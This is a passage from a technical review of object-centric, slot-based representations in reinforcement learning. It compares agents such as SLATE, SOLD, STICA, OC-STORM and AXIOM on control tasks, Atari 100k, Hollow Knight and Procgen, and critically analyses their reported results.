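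Property Comparison also requires the agent to compare colours and shapes separately, because matching whole objects can leave more than one candidate. Among two blue squares, a blue triangle and a green triangle, the target is the green triangle because nothing else is green, but the blue triangle has no duplicate either. Slots don't necessarily keep colour and shape apart, but SLATE still reached 98 percent.

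Region features could in principle support the same comparisons, and Yoon and colleagues also gave them a transformer. They attribute the failure to the lack of object-level units. This is plausible for the masked autoencoder, because its patches are 16 pixels wide and the objects about 10, so an object in a random position crosses a patch border roughly four times in five. The transformer must then group each object's pieces before it can compare objects. However, the study tested only two region encoders, both with coarse grids, so its result doesn't rule out that finer grids or features from a large pretrained vision network would succeed.

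Pretraining alone does not explain SLATE's lead on Object Comparison, because it helped very little without the slots. The SLATE-CNN encoder, which compresses features from SLATE's convolutional layers into a single vector, scored 24.9 percent on the task.

Slots without pretraining did only moderately well. An encoder with a separate CNN for each object vector learned from reward alone and reached 53.7 percent. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the rare rewards gave it too little to learn from.

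### Slots need the right aggregator

Yoon and colleagues tested how much the aggregator mattered by keeping SLATE's slots and replacing the transformer with a plain feedforward network (MLP).

| Task | SLATE with transformer | SLATE with MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Object Interaction | 78.7% | 3.0% |
| Object Comparison | 97.9% | 23.8% |
| Property Comparison | 98.0% | 22.9% |

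When an MLP replaces the transformer, the agent with slots still finds a blue square easily, but it falls to chance on the comparison tasks, about where the CNN was. The region encoders, which had a transformer but no slots, also scored at chance. The 59-point gain therefore requires both slots and a transformer. A study that tested slots only with an MLP would have concluded that object structure is useless for comparing objects.

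However, the MLP has no built-in way to compare slots, and it must also handle slots that arrive in no fixed order. Yoon and colleagues tested two more aggregators on Property Comparison that help separate these problems. Deep Sets, the simplest kind, processes each slot separately and sums the results, so order doesn't matter but slots never interact before the sum. A relation network sums over every pair of slots instead.

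| Aggregator | True state | SLATE | Large Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96.8% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Deep Sets | 88.0% | 51.3% | 65.0% |
| Relation network | 87.0% | 15.0% | 41.0% |

SLATE's score rises from 22.9 percent with the MLP to 51.3 percent with Deep Sets, which ignores slot order, so sensitivity to order accounts for some of the MLP's low score. The relation network did worse than Deep Sets, even though it explicitly examines every pair, which is supposedly what the task requires. Yoon and colleagues took its settings from earlier work and did not tune them for this task, so poor training may be the reason.

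Deep Sets also reaches 88 percent on true states without pairwise comparison, so an agent doesn't strictly need it. A sum can keep a count and a total of positions for each colour and each shape. In the scene with one green triangle, the count for green is one, so the total for green is the target's position. This shortcut requires knowing every object's colour, shape and position exactly. The true state gives these properties directly, while a slot mixes them together, which is probably why Deep Sets does much worse on slots.

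On Object Interaction, the choice of aggregator changes the results even more. The agent with the true state scored 79.5 percent with an MLP and 2.7 percent with a transformer, while SLATE scored 3.0 percent with the MLP and 78.7 percent with the transformer. Someone who tested only the transformer could wrongly conclude that an agent can't learn the task from the true state.

Slot Attention's failure on Object Interaction is also hard to blame on its slots. Its FG-ARI on that task was 93.6 percent, slightly better than SLATE's 91.9. The large version scored 4.7 percent with a transformer but 27.3 percent with Deep Sets. Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE's slots suit a transformer aggregator because SLATE also learned them with a transformer decoder. This explanation is reasonable and fits SLATE's larger drop when they removed the transformer. One failed pairing of slots and aggregator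 is therefore weak evidence about object-centric latents in general.

### Clutter matters too

An agent with a fixed target doesn't need to compare objects, but it still has to pick the target out of the scene. With four objects in Object Goal, the CNN and SLATE perform about equally. When Yoon and colleagues trained them with six, SLATE reached 95.0 percent and the CNN only 74.6 percent. The advantage of slots grew from about zero to about 20 points, although the agent's task was the same.

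The VAE's success rate on Object Goal drops earlier, from 99.9 percent with one object to 68.6 percent with three. Its single fixed-size vector has to describe every object and record which colour belongs to which position. The claim that one object is enough therefore applies only to scenes with few objects.

Slots are not enough for the hardest comparison tasks. Yoon and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding colours, shapes and finally a second size. Learning slowed down, and no agent learned the hardest Property Comparison task within 2 million steps, including the one given the true state. SLATE stayed close to the true-state agent throughout, so the difficulty lay in learning the comparison, and better slots would not have helped much.

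### SOLD puts the comparison inside a world model

The PPO results leave open whether slots still help once a network also has to predict how they change. SOLD is a good test because it copies much of DreamerV3's training method while storing the scene in slots. It works as follows:

1. A SAVi encoder turns each frame into between two and ten slots, depending on the environment. It runs three rounds of Slot Attention on the first frame and one on each later frame.
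2. A transformer takes all the slots and actions so far and predicts the next set of slots.
3. Another transformer, the Slot Aggregation Transformer, turns the history of slots into one summary vector per time step.
4. The actor and critic learn from these summaries in imagined rollouts of 15 steps.

During training, the dynamics model receives its own predictions as input for the next step, so that it learns to cope with its own errors. Its loss is

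$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\sum_t\left(\lVert\hat{Z}_t-Z_t\rVert^2+\lVert\hat{o}_t-o_t\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\hat{Z}_t$ are the predicted slots, $Z_t$ the slots that the encoder extracts from the real frame, $\hat{o}_t$ the image decoded from the prediction and $o_t$ the real image. The model makes a single prediction, whereas DreamerV3 samples from a distribution over next states. Mosbach and colleagues list the single prediction as a limitation in unpredictable environments.

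The reward, value and policy networks each have their own Slot Aggregation Transformer, which summarizes the slots. It adds one learned output token per time step to the slots. This token attends to current and past slots, and its final value becomes the summary. Four extra tokens per step give the network room for intermediate results. Attention to older slots carries a penalty that grows with their age, but the network can overcome it. In one pushing episode, the actor still attended to the goal marker 15 steps after it was last visible.

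Mosbach and colleagues built eight robot tasks. In Reach, the gripper has to move to a target, and the reward at each step depends on the distance $d$ between them in metres:

$$r=e^{-20d}$$

The reward is 1 at the target, 0.37 at 5 centimetres away and 0.14 at 10. In Push and Pick, the agent must move a block to a goal position. The distance from block to goal determines 90 percent of the maximum reward, and the distance from gripper to block determines the rest. An episode succeeds if the gripper or block is within 5 centimetres of its destination at the last step.

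The next table gives the final success rates from Mosbach and colleagues and the performance loss from object-centric latents, relative to the better of the two unstructured agents on each task.

| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD | Cost of slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, fixed target | 87.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% | −0.3 |
| Push, fixed target | 97.1% | 72.7% | 82.8% | +14.3 |
| Pick, fixed target | 96.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% | +10.9 |
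| Reach, reddest object | 45.6% | 79.1% | 91.1% | −12.0 |
| Reach, odd one out | 14.6% | 31.4% | 91.8% | −60.4 |
| Reach, odd one out of five | 13.9% | 15.7% | 69.6% | −53.9 |
| Push, odd one out | 70.0% | 12.2% | 80.6% | −10.6 |
| Pick, odd one out | 33.9% | 9.8% | 56.4% | −22.5 |

Across the four odd-one-out tasks, SOLD averages 74.6 percent, against 33.1 for DreamerV3 and 17.3 for TD-MPC2.

An agent can't identify the reddest object without comparing it to the others, so it makes more sense to count the reddest-object task as relational, although Mosbach and colleagues group it with the fixed-target tasks. On the other three fixed-target tasks, DreamerV3 averages 93.7 percent and SOLD 88.8 percent. SOLD's 7.7-point lead over DreamerV3 on the original group of four easier tasks therefore came entirely from the reddest-object task. On the relational tasks, now five, SOLD averages 77.9 percent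 and DreamerV3 35.6 percent.

DreamerV3's lead on fixed-target Push is one of the better-established cases in this field of object structure lowering performance. With three seeds and standard deviations of 1 and 2 points, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 18 points. On fixed-target Pick, SOLD varied much more between seeds, and the interval includes zero. SOLD's leads on the odd-one-out versions of Push and Pick are also too small to distinguish from noise. It clearly wins only on the three relational Reach tasks, where the robot touches nothing on the way to the target.

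This fits the results from Yoon and colleagues, including the lack of any gain on Object Interaction, their only pushing task. It is also narrower than the overall average suggests. There is strong evidence that slots help an agent decide where to go, but much less that they help it move a block there.

DreamerV3's 70 percent on odd-one-out Push is surprisingly high. An agent that picked a block at random could expect about 26 percent, assuming scenes with three, four and five objects are equally common. DreamerV3 must therefore have learned to find the odd block much of the time, from a single undivided state. On odd-one-out Reach, it scored 14.6 percent, less than if it had gone to a random object. Both tasks require the same comparison, so an inability to represent it can't be the only reason for the low Reach score. Something about training on Reach seems to have hurt DreamerV3's performance,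 and better tuning might narrow the 60-point gap.

Mosbach and colleagues also state that SOLD learned more efficiently than both baselines on every task except fixed-target Reach, even counting its pretraining frames. They base this on learning curves for return, while the table gives final success rates. An agent can learn faster and still end with a lower success rate, so the better choice on fixed-target Push depends on how much data is available.

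### Scenes with only one thing in them

Mosbach and colleagues ran SOLD on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite that have almost no object structure. Its return was 497 out of a possible 1,000 on Cartpole-Balance, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and 645 on Finger-Spin, where the agent flicks a hinged body to keep it turning. SOLD also succeeded every time on two Meta-World robot tasks, pressing a button and hammering a nail.

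On Cartpole-Balance, the encoder put the cart, the pole and their shadow in one slot and the background in another. A single vector therefore describes everything that moves, much as in an unstructured agent. The slots can still filter out the background, but they don't give the agent separate objects to reason about.

A return of 497 looks low for such a simple task, which hints at a performance loss. Mosbach and colleagues report these returns without a baseline, so the size of any loss is unknown. The closest reference is the protocol of Hafner and colleagues, who train a DreamerV3 agent the same size as SOLD on 20 image-based control tasks for 1 million environment steps, with every action repeated twice and five seeds. But Mosbach and colleagues do not report how many steps SOLD was trained for on Cartpole-Balance or Finger-Spin, so comparing its scores with DreamerV3's would not measure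 the loss for the same amount of training. That would require running both agents for the same number of steps, including SOLD's pretraining frames.

### STICA learns its slots from scratch

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduces STICA, a slot world model that needs no pretraining, object labels or random exploration phase. STICA and its baselines each use 100,000 environment steps in total, so the usual objection that pretraining frames go uncounted doesn't apply.

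STICA extends TWM, an unstructured transformer world model, and represents each frame with five slots. A separate learned vector, the same at every time step, describes the static background, so the slots can describe things that move or change. Because the slots come out in random order, STICA pairs each predicted slot with the most similar slot from the real frame before computing the loss.

The policy and value networks are transformers that use a small network to give each slot $k$ a relevance score $p_k$ between 0 and 1. The transformer multiplies the action token's attention weight on that slot by $p_k$, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two slots each get 40 percent of the attention, the token itself gets 20 percent, and the slots' scores are 0.9 and 0.1. After rescaling, the slots get 60 and 7 percent. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causal attention, by which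 they mean dependence between tokens, not causal inference.

They tested STICA on three of the tasks from Yoon and colleagues and averaged three runs.

| Task | TWM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 72.7% | 67.7% | – | 73.7% |
| Object Interaction | 8.0% | 15.6% | – | 33.3% |
| Object Reaching | 77.2% | 69.7% | 59.0% | 86.7% |

TD-MPC2 is missing from the flat tasks because it is designed for continuous actions. The scores are much lower than the best 2023 scores because these agents trained for a twentieth as many environment steps.

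Object Goal again shows almost no difference. On Object Interaction, STICA leads by 18 points, whereas SLATE with PPO only matched the CNN and learned more slowly. The two studies use different algorithms. At 100,000 steps every agent is far from solving the task, so STICA's lead could shrink with more training, but it is evidence that slots can help with pushing when the agent has little data.

Nishimoto and Matsubara left out both comparison tasks because the tasks did not match the purpose of causal attention. The omission is understandable, since every object in an odd-one-out scene is relevant to finding the target, and a network that learns to ignore most slots would gain little. But STICA was therefore tested only on the tasks with a fixed target, and the results don't show whether a slot world model without pretraining can learn to compare objects.

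The larger test uses Safety Gym, a set of 3D navigation tasks seen from the agent's own viewpoint. In the Goal tasks, the agent drives to a green cylinder, which then moves somewhere else. In the Button tasks, it must press the green button among several yellow ones while avoiding moving cubes. A different button then turns green. Level 2 has more objects than level 1. The Point agent has separate controls for turning and driving, and the Car agent has two independently driven wheels. The numbers are average returns.

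| Task | PPO | TWM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 5.00 | 9.89 | 19.13 | 8.00 | 13.63 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 4.43 | 8.87 | 13.64 | 6.50 | 13.64 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 3.15 | 16.89 | 16.32 | 2.57 | 17.09 |
| Car, Goal 2 | 1.46 | 17.25 | 15.30 | 1.24 | 18.27 |
| Point, Button 1 | 4.94 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 4.31 | 11.52 |
| Point, Button 2 | 3.78 | 0.23 | 4.16 | 4.84 | 5.97 |
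| Car, Button 1 | 0.95 | 3.79 | 5.20 | 1.90 | 9.65 |
| Car, Button 2 | 1.51 | 7.40 | 3.87 | 0.48 | 9.25 |

STICA has the highest mean return across all eight tasks, 12.38 compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3. Nishimoto and Matsubara describe it as the best agent on every task except the first Point task, but it only ties with DreamerV3 on the second Point task.

STICA's advantage over DreamerV3 in the overall mean comes entirely from the four Button tasks, where STICA averages 9.1 and DreamerV3 4.3. On the four Goal tasks, DreamerV3 averages slightly higher, at 16.1 to STICA's 15.7.

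The Button tasks are not relational, because the target is always green. But several buttons share the same shape, the target keeps changing, and obstacles move. The tasks resemble the six-object version of Object Goal, where slots helped with a fixed target once the scene became crowded. Crowding can't be the only factor, since STICA's lead on the Button tasks was smaller at level 2, which has more objects.

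On the first Point task, DreamerV3's return was 5.5 points higher than STICA's, a difference of about 40 percent. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that an undivided latent may be enough there because the scene has fewer and less varied objects. That fits the results on Object Goal, but the Car version of the same task ended in a near tie.

STICA's ablations show more clearly what the slots contribute. Nishimoto and Matsubara started from TWM and added STICA's parts step by step on two Button tasks. Replacing the unstructured world model with an object-centric one improved the return only marginally. Adding transformer policy and value networks that read the slots improved it noticeably. Background removal helped modestly, and causal attention brought another large improvement. As with SLATE's aggregator and ROCA's graph networks, most of the benefit appeared only when the policy and value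 networks could process the slots as separate objects.

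## Atari and other games: object features from segmentation networks

The slot encoders in the control experiments learned to find objects in plain scenes with a few solid shapes. Video games have smaller objects, busier backgrounds and often many more things moving at once. Slots learned without labels have mostly worked poorly in games, so some researchers now take their object features from a segmentation network already trained to outline objects in ordinary images.

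### Crafter: finding objects from reward alone

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022), an early study of object-centric agents in a game, suggests why outside help is useful. It used Crafter, a 2D game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent collects wood and stone, fights zombies and crafts tools. The agent earns most of its reward by unlocking 22 achievements. The Crafter score is a geometric average of the success rates on those achievements, so a rare success at a hard one counts for a lot. Every agent was trained with PPO for 1 million steps, with ten seeds.

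The better object-centric agent applied attention to fixed patches of the image and scored 11.1. The best pixel agent without memory scored 11.6, and a version with recurrent memory scored 12.1. The object-centric agents had no recurrent memory, so 11.6 is the fairer baseline. The difference of 0.5 points is within the noise, even with ten seeds.

Fixed patches count as an unstructured latent under the definitions used here. Stanić and colleagues' second agent, which had eight slots, is the closer test of object structure. It scored 10.0 when the slots attended to patches 16 pixels wide, but only 6.9 when each slot could choose its own pixels. Making the slots compete, as in Slot Attention, also lowered the score, to 7.1. Stanić and colleagues suspect that the agent with free slots first had to discover what an object was, and that patches made this easier because all objects in Crafter have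 the same size. But the patches match objects only loosely, since nine cells span the 64-pixel image and a 16-pixel patch therefore covers about five cells.

The patch agent did better than the best pixel agent when the number of objects changed. Across eight pairs of training and test worlds, it averaged 11.1 on the test worlds, compared with 10.2 for the pixel agent. But it also led in the training worlds, by 14.5 to 13.4, so better generalization can't account for its whole lead on the test worlds.

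### How OC-STORM works

OC-STORM does not have to discover objects from reward. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built it from STORM, the transformer-based relative of DreamerV3, in the following steps:

1. A person decides which objects matter and outlines them in a few frames, six for each Atari game. Pong has three objects, the two paddles and the ball.
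2. A frozen video segmentation network, either Cutie or SAM2, uses those outlines to track the objects. For each object it outputs one vector, with 2,048 numbers from Cutie or 256 from SAM2.
3. A separate pixel branch shrinks the whole frame to 64 by 64 pixels.
4. Encoders turn each object vector into a code of 16 discrete variables with 16 possible values each. The frame gets a larger code, with 32 variables and 32 possible values.
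5. A transformer alternates between two kinds of attention. The first links all the objects and the frame at one moment, and the second links each of them to its own past.
6. From the result, the model predicts the next codes, the reward and whether the episode ends.
7. The actor and critic learn in imagined rollouts of 16 steps, much as in DreamerV3.

The case for using object features is that world models can miss small objects when they learn by reconstructing images. Reconstruction loss sums errors over all pixels, and a 6-by-6-pixel character covers less than 1 percent of a 64-by-64-pixel frame. A model can therefore reconstruct the background, omit the character and still have a low loss. Zhang and colleagues found this in the action game Hollow Knight, where STORM reconstructed the scenery accurately but failed to reconstruct the boss that the agent was supposed to fight.

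OC-STORM's policy concatenates all the codes and feeds them to a feedforward network. SLATE performed very poorly with that arrangement on the comparison tasks of Yoon and colleagues, but its slots can come out in a different order each time, whereas OC-STORM always lists the ball in Pong in the same position. An attention-based policy did not outperform the feedforward one in Boxing or Pong. In Pong, it learned to return the ball just as quickly but took longer to learn to score. So an object-centric agent may not need a special aggregator if the number of objects is fixed and a tracker keeps them in the same order.

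### Working out a score on Atari 100k

Atari scores are not comparable between games, so researchers convert them to human-normalized scores:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

The random and human reference scores are fixed numbers from an earlier study, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for all 26 games. In Hero, random play scores 1,027 and a professional human 30,826. STORM scored 11,434 and OC-STORM 6,441:

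$$\frac{11{,}434-1{,}027}{30{,}826-1{,}027}=34.9\%\qquad\frac{6{,}441-1{,}027}{30{,}826-1{,}027}=18.2\%$$

Adding object features lowered the human-normalized score in Hero by 16.7 percentage points but raised it in Kangaroo by 23.7. In Kangaroo, the random-play score of 52 counts as 0 percent and the human score of 3,035 as 100 percent. On this scale, STORM's 3,512 is 116.0 percent and OC-STORM's 4,218 is 139.7 percent.

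Zhang and colleagues trained every version with five seeds per game and evaluated each seed over 20 episodes. The table gives their means and medians over all 26 games, and the last column gives the mean without Krull.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean without Krull |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6% | 33.2% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie vectors | 119.4% | 42.6% | 104% |
| STORM | 114.2% | 42.5% | 100% |
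| STORM with Cutie masks | 107.2% | 35.5% | 92% |
| STORM with SAM2 vectors | 124.6% | 35.0% | 97% |
| OC-STORM (Cutie vectors) | 134.8% | 43.8% | 110% |

OC-STORM's mean is 20.6 points higher than STORM's, but its median is only 1.3 points higher, because a few games dominate the mean. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) warn in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for these agents and produce scores so high that they inflate the average. In Krull, OC-STORM raised the score from 461 to 760 percent of the human range. Spread over 26 games, that improvement adds 11.5 points to the mean, more than half the total gain. Boxing and Road Runner account for most of the rest.

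The median has the opposite weakness. With 26 games, it depends only on the middle two, so large gains in other games don't affect it. Averaging the middle 14 games is a compromise, and gives about 64 percent for STORM and 72 percent for OC-STORM. This 8-point gain is probably a better summary than either 20.6 or 1.3.

The gain seems real, because OC-STORM beat STORM in 18 games, lost in seven and tied in one. If object features made no difference, it would win 18 or more of the 25 untied games only about 2 percent of the time. The DreamerV3 result is also reassuring, since none of its 12.8-point gain comes from Krull.

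Hero, Gopher and James Bond got worse on both backbones, with Hero falling from 19.3 to 9.0 percent on DreamerV3. That drop is puzzling because the pixel branch still gives the agent everything it had before. The extra object codes may have made the world model harder to train, or the agent may have come to rely on them in a game where they leave out something important.

### Where the network can detect everything

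Zhang and colleagues also split the games by whether Cutie or SAM2 could reliably identify every object that matters. In the 13 games where this worked, the mean rose from 147.7 to 186.2 percent. In the other 13, it rose only from 80.8 to 83.4 percent.

Krull, Boxing and Road Runner are all in the detectable group, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. Without Krull, the detectable group's gain shrinks from 38.5 to about 17 points, still well above the other group's 2.6. OC-STORM also won 11 of the 13 detectable games, compared with seven of the others. The games may have been grouped with some hindsight, since the split was an additional analysis of the scores, but it makes sense that object features help when they capture the information needed to play the game, and on average they do little harm otherwise.

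### Against the best published scores

All six versions in the table use a lightweight configuration, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that the same settings would also work for high-resolution games. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves the unstructured baselines below their published scores.

DreamerV3's published mean differs between papers. It is 112 percent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), 125 percent in *NASDAQ* (2026) and 128 percent in the appendix on OC-STORM. All three sources take the scores from earlier publications, so the differences probably come from different versions of the DreamerV3 results. All three means are above the lightweight agent's 106.6 percent. Most of the gap between 106.6 and 128 percent comes from one game, Up N Down, where the published agent scored 49,456 and the lightweight one 5,009.

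The next table compares OC-STORM with published results for other agents, none of which divides the scene by object. EMERALD is the agent from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, and DIAMOND generates future frames with a diffusion model. BBF is a model-free agent with a large network. The agent in the last row, from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), averages the value estimates of several networks.

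| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| STORM, lightweight | 114.2% | 42.5% |
| OC-STORM, lightweight | 134.8% | 43.8% |
| STORM, published | 126.6% | 58.0% |
| EMERALD | 134% | 51% |
| DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% |
| BBF | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| Ensemble Q-learning | 179.9% | 104.5% |

Against the published STORM, OC-STORM's lead in the mean shrinks to about 8 points, and its median is 14 points lower, so whether it comes out ahead depends on which average one uses. OC-STORM might also improve in a full-size configuration, but without that experiment, it is unknown whether the object features would still help.

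The strongest unstructured agents are far ahead on both measures. The table leaves out EfficientZeroV2, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named as the state of the art in 2025. Feigenbaum and colleagues have since improved on BBF by training five copies together. With two training updates per decision, this raised the average over the middle half of all runs from 84 to 96 percent but took about eight times as much computation. The closest available figure for OC-STORM is the 72 percent for its 14 middle games.

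Unstructured agents currently get the highest Atari scores. But BBF differs from OC-STORM in nearly everything, including its lack of a world model for planning or imagined training, so comparing the two doesn't show how adding Cutie's vectors would affect BBF. A stronger agent may already extract most of the information that the vectors supply, and the near tie between ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 is weak evidence of this.

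### Hollow Knight

Atari's flat colours make objects easy to separate from the background, so Zhang and colleagues expected object features to help more in a game with richer images. They chose boss fights from Hollow Knight, where particles and scenery move around the fighters. The agent decides which of eight keys to press or release about nine times a second, so 100,000 decisions take about 3.1 hours. It earns 1 point for an ordinary hit on the boss and a different amount for stronger or weaker attacks. During training, the world model treats every hit the agent takes as the end of an episode.

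The table averages three seeds with 20 test fights each.

| Boss | STORM return | OC-STORM return | STORM wins | OC-STORM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 35.0 | 41.7 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Hornet Protector | 28.1 | 32.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Mage Lord | 19.6 | 28.0 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Mantis Lords | 33.2 | 35.2 | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Mawlek | 36.9 | 37.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Pure Vessel | 8.9 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

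OC-STORM has a higher return than STORM against every boss, and its average win rate is 64 percent, compared with 52 percent for STORM. The most convincing difference is against Mage Lord, where STORM wins 5 percent of its fights and OC-STORM wins 48 percent, a gap that is hard to explain by luck in the test fights. When both agents trained for 400,000 decisions against Pure Vessel, one of the hardest bosses in the game, OC-STORM won 13.3 percent of its fights and STORM 6.7 percent.

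Against God Tamer, OC-STORM's return rose while its win rate fell by 15 points. The return measures how much damage the agent deals, so it can rise even when the agent wins less often. With 60 fights per agent, the 15-point difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to report both numbers.

These results support the claim that object features help when the background is complicated. The evidence is narrower than on Atari, though, because STORM is the only baseline trained under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a community-built model-free agent against Hornet Protector. Their own agent learned faster, but they warn that the comparison isn't strictly fair because the two setups differ in many ways.

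### Vectors worked better than masks

A segmentation network can describe an object with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it, or with a vector, which summarizes what those pixels look like and where they are. The robot agent FOCUS used masks. To compare the two formats, Zhang and colleagues fed STORM masks from Cutie instead of vectors.

Masks gave a mean of 107.2 percent and vectors 134.8 percent. Both versions used the same tracker, so better detection can't explain the difference. Masks also did worse than STORM with no object information.

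Resolution can explain some of it. Cutie works on frames of 420 by 320 pixels, and its vectors summarize the objects at that size, but the masks have to shrink to the world model's 64 by 64 grid. A ball that covers a few pixels in the original may almost disappear. Larger masks would keep it, but doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels. Masks are also noisy at the edges, so the world model has to predict flicker unrelated to the game. The experiment therefore tests masks that an agent could use with little compute, and it doesn't prove that a high-resolution mask lacks the necessary information.

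The choice of segmentation network also mattered. SAM2 segments video better than Cutie on standard benchmarks, but its vectors gave the lower mean, 124.6 percent, and did slightly worse than plain STORM when Krull was excluded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the two networks form their vectors. Cutie pools visual features from inside the object's mask, whereas SAM2 produces a prototype for recognizing the object. The prototype may lose the object's position, which is often the most important information for an agent that has to dodge or catch something.

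Cutie's vectors seem to contain each object's position and pose. Zhang and colleagues trained a small decoder on 10,000 frames of Boxing, and it could redraw both boxers in the right places and poses from their two vectors alone. The decoder could do the same with SAM2's vectors, but it needed more training.

### When detection fails

To simulate detection failures, Zhang and colleagues randomly replaced object vectors with zeros in Boxing and Pong. They removed the pixel branch for this test so that the agent couldn't fall back on it. Performance dropped as failures became more frequent, but the agent still learned with unreliable detections.

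Random failures are probably easier for the world model to handle than Cutie's real ones. If the ball in Pong disappears for one frame, the model can estimate its position from its earlier path. Cutie tends to fail when an object looks unlike the annotated examples, such as when a boxer throws a punch or a paddle is partly off the screen. These failures can last several frames and often come at important moments. Annotating more frames made performance more robust because the extra examples covered more of these cases.

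The effect of leaving out an object varied greatly by object. Scores fell sharply without the object the player controls, but in Breakout, tracking the brick wall could make the agent worse. Cutie represents the whole wall as one object, and this representation barely changes when a single brick disappears, even though the player should aim for the gaps.

### Why the pixel branch has to stay

The first of the two main limits Zhang and colleagues name is difficulty tracking identical objects. Video trackers mostly learn to follow one target, and they can mix up several copies of an object or lose one. For example, Cutie sometimes loses track of one of the lords in the Mantis Lords fight.

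The second limit is spatial layout. Walls, boundaries and tunnels determine where an agent can go, but none of them fits well into a single object vector. In Gopher, the gopher digs tunnels that change shape during play. Zhang and colleagues annotated only two objects in that game and left the tunnels out.

If OC-STORM had only object vectors, its latent in Gopher would include the gopher's position but not where the gopher can go next. The missing lord would also be absent from the latent. The pixel branch covers both cases because it encodes the whole frame, including anything not identified as an object. Boxing and Pong have a fixed arena and a few distinct objects, so the agent can learn them from object vectors alone.

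OC-STORM keeps a pixel branch and adds objects to its unstructured latent instead of replacing it, so its scores don't measure how much performance a fully object-centric latent would lose. In Pong, the frame code has 1,024 entries and the three object codes have 768 in total, so a person who inspects only the objects sees less than half of what the policy uses. OC-STORM shows that extra object features can raise the score, with some additional labelling and computing time, but a readable agent would have to do without the frame code, which nobody can easily read.

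### AXIOM and its 10,000-step games

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent with no pixel branch and no neural network. Its developers, at the company VERSES, built it from four statistical mixture models that update after every frame:

1. The slot model groups pixels by colour and position. Each slot stores an object's position, colour, width and height.
2. The identity model sorts the slots into types, so that two objects of the same kind can share what the agent has learned.
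3. The motion model keeps a library of simple movements, such as falling or bouncing, for all objects to use. Each movement $l$ predicts an object's next state $x_t$ with a linear rule, $x_t=D_l x_{t-1}+b_l$.
4. The interaction model uses the object's state, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action to predict which movement comes next and what reward follows.

When no existing component explains a new observation, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge redundant components. It plans by simulating different action sequences and choosing one with a high total of expected reward and a bonus for actions expected to provide new information.

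AXIOM's developers compared it with DreamerV3 and BBF on ten games. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, a tenth as many decisions as in Atari 100k, on each of ten seeds. The table gives total reward over training, and a negative cost means that AXIOM earned more.

| Game | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | BBF | Cost against DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −114 | −90 | −24 |
| Bounce | 27 | 14 | −1 | −13 |
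| Cross | −68 | −27 | −48 | +41 |
| Drive | −49 | −45 | −37 | +4 |
| Explode | 180 | 35 | 101 | −145 |
| Fruits | 182 | 60 | 86 | −122 |
| Gold | 190 | −21 | −26 | −211 |
| Hunt | 206 | 6 | 4 | −200 |
| Impact | 189 | 168 | 122 | −21 |
| Jump | −55 | −55 | −96 | 0 |

AXIOM scores far higher than the baselines in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. The AXIOM paper states that it matched or beat both baselines in every game, but in the reported results DreamerV3 leads by 41 points in Cross and BBF leads by 12 in Drive. Both leads are too large to be noise with ten seeds.

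Those two losses probably have little to do with objects. With only the learning bonus removed, AXIOM's reward rose from −68 to −7 in Cross and from −49 to −32 in Drive, which beats both baselines. The bonus had led the agent into situations that were informative but lowered its reward.

The bigger reservation is that the games match AXIOM's built-in assumptions almost exactly. AXIOM's developers designed the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, themselves. Its objects are single-colour shapes that move along smooth paths and rarely interact, and AXIOM groups pixels by colour, predicts motion with linear rules and considers only the nearest neighbour. DreamerV3 and BBF have to learn these regularities from 10,000 steps. They also received smaller images, 96 and 84 pixels wide, while AXIOM used the full 210 by 160 pixel frames.

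A benchmark like this can still be useful because it shows that correct assumptions about objects can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. Each part of AXIOM's latent also has a meaning people can read directly. DreamerV3 and BBF improved with more training in games where they had looked no better than random, so AXIOM's advantage is that it learns faster. But the result doesn't show that object structure would help in games whose objects break AXIOM's assumptions. The developers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand and leave Atari and Minecraft to future work.

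### Dyn-O on Procgen

*Dyn-O* uses a segmentation network only during training. Its slot encoder starts from the patch features of Cosmos, a large pretrained image model. Early in training, SAM2's masks limit which patches each slot may attend to. Training then uses the masks less and less often, until the encoder can find objects without them and the agent no longer has to run SAM2 at every step.

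Training the encoder with masks improved the slots, but they are still far from separating objects cleanly. The average FG-ARI across four Procgen games was 0.51, compared with 0.33 for an encoder trained without masks. Scores with masks ranged from 0.27 in CoinRun to 0.80 in Big Fish, where fish swim across open water.

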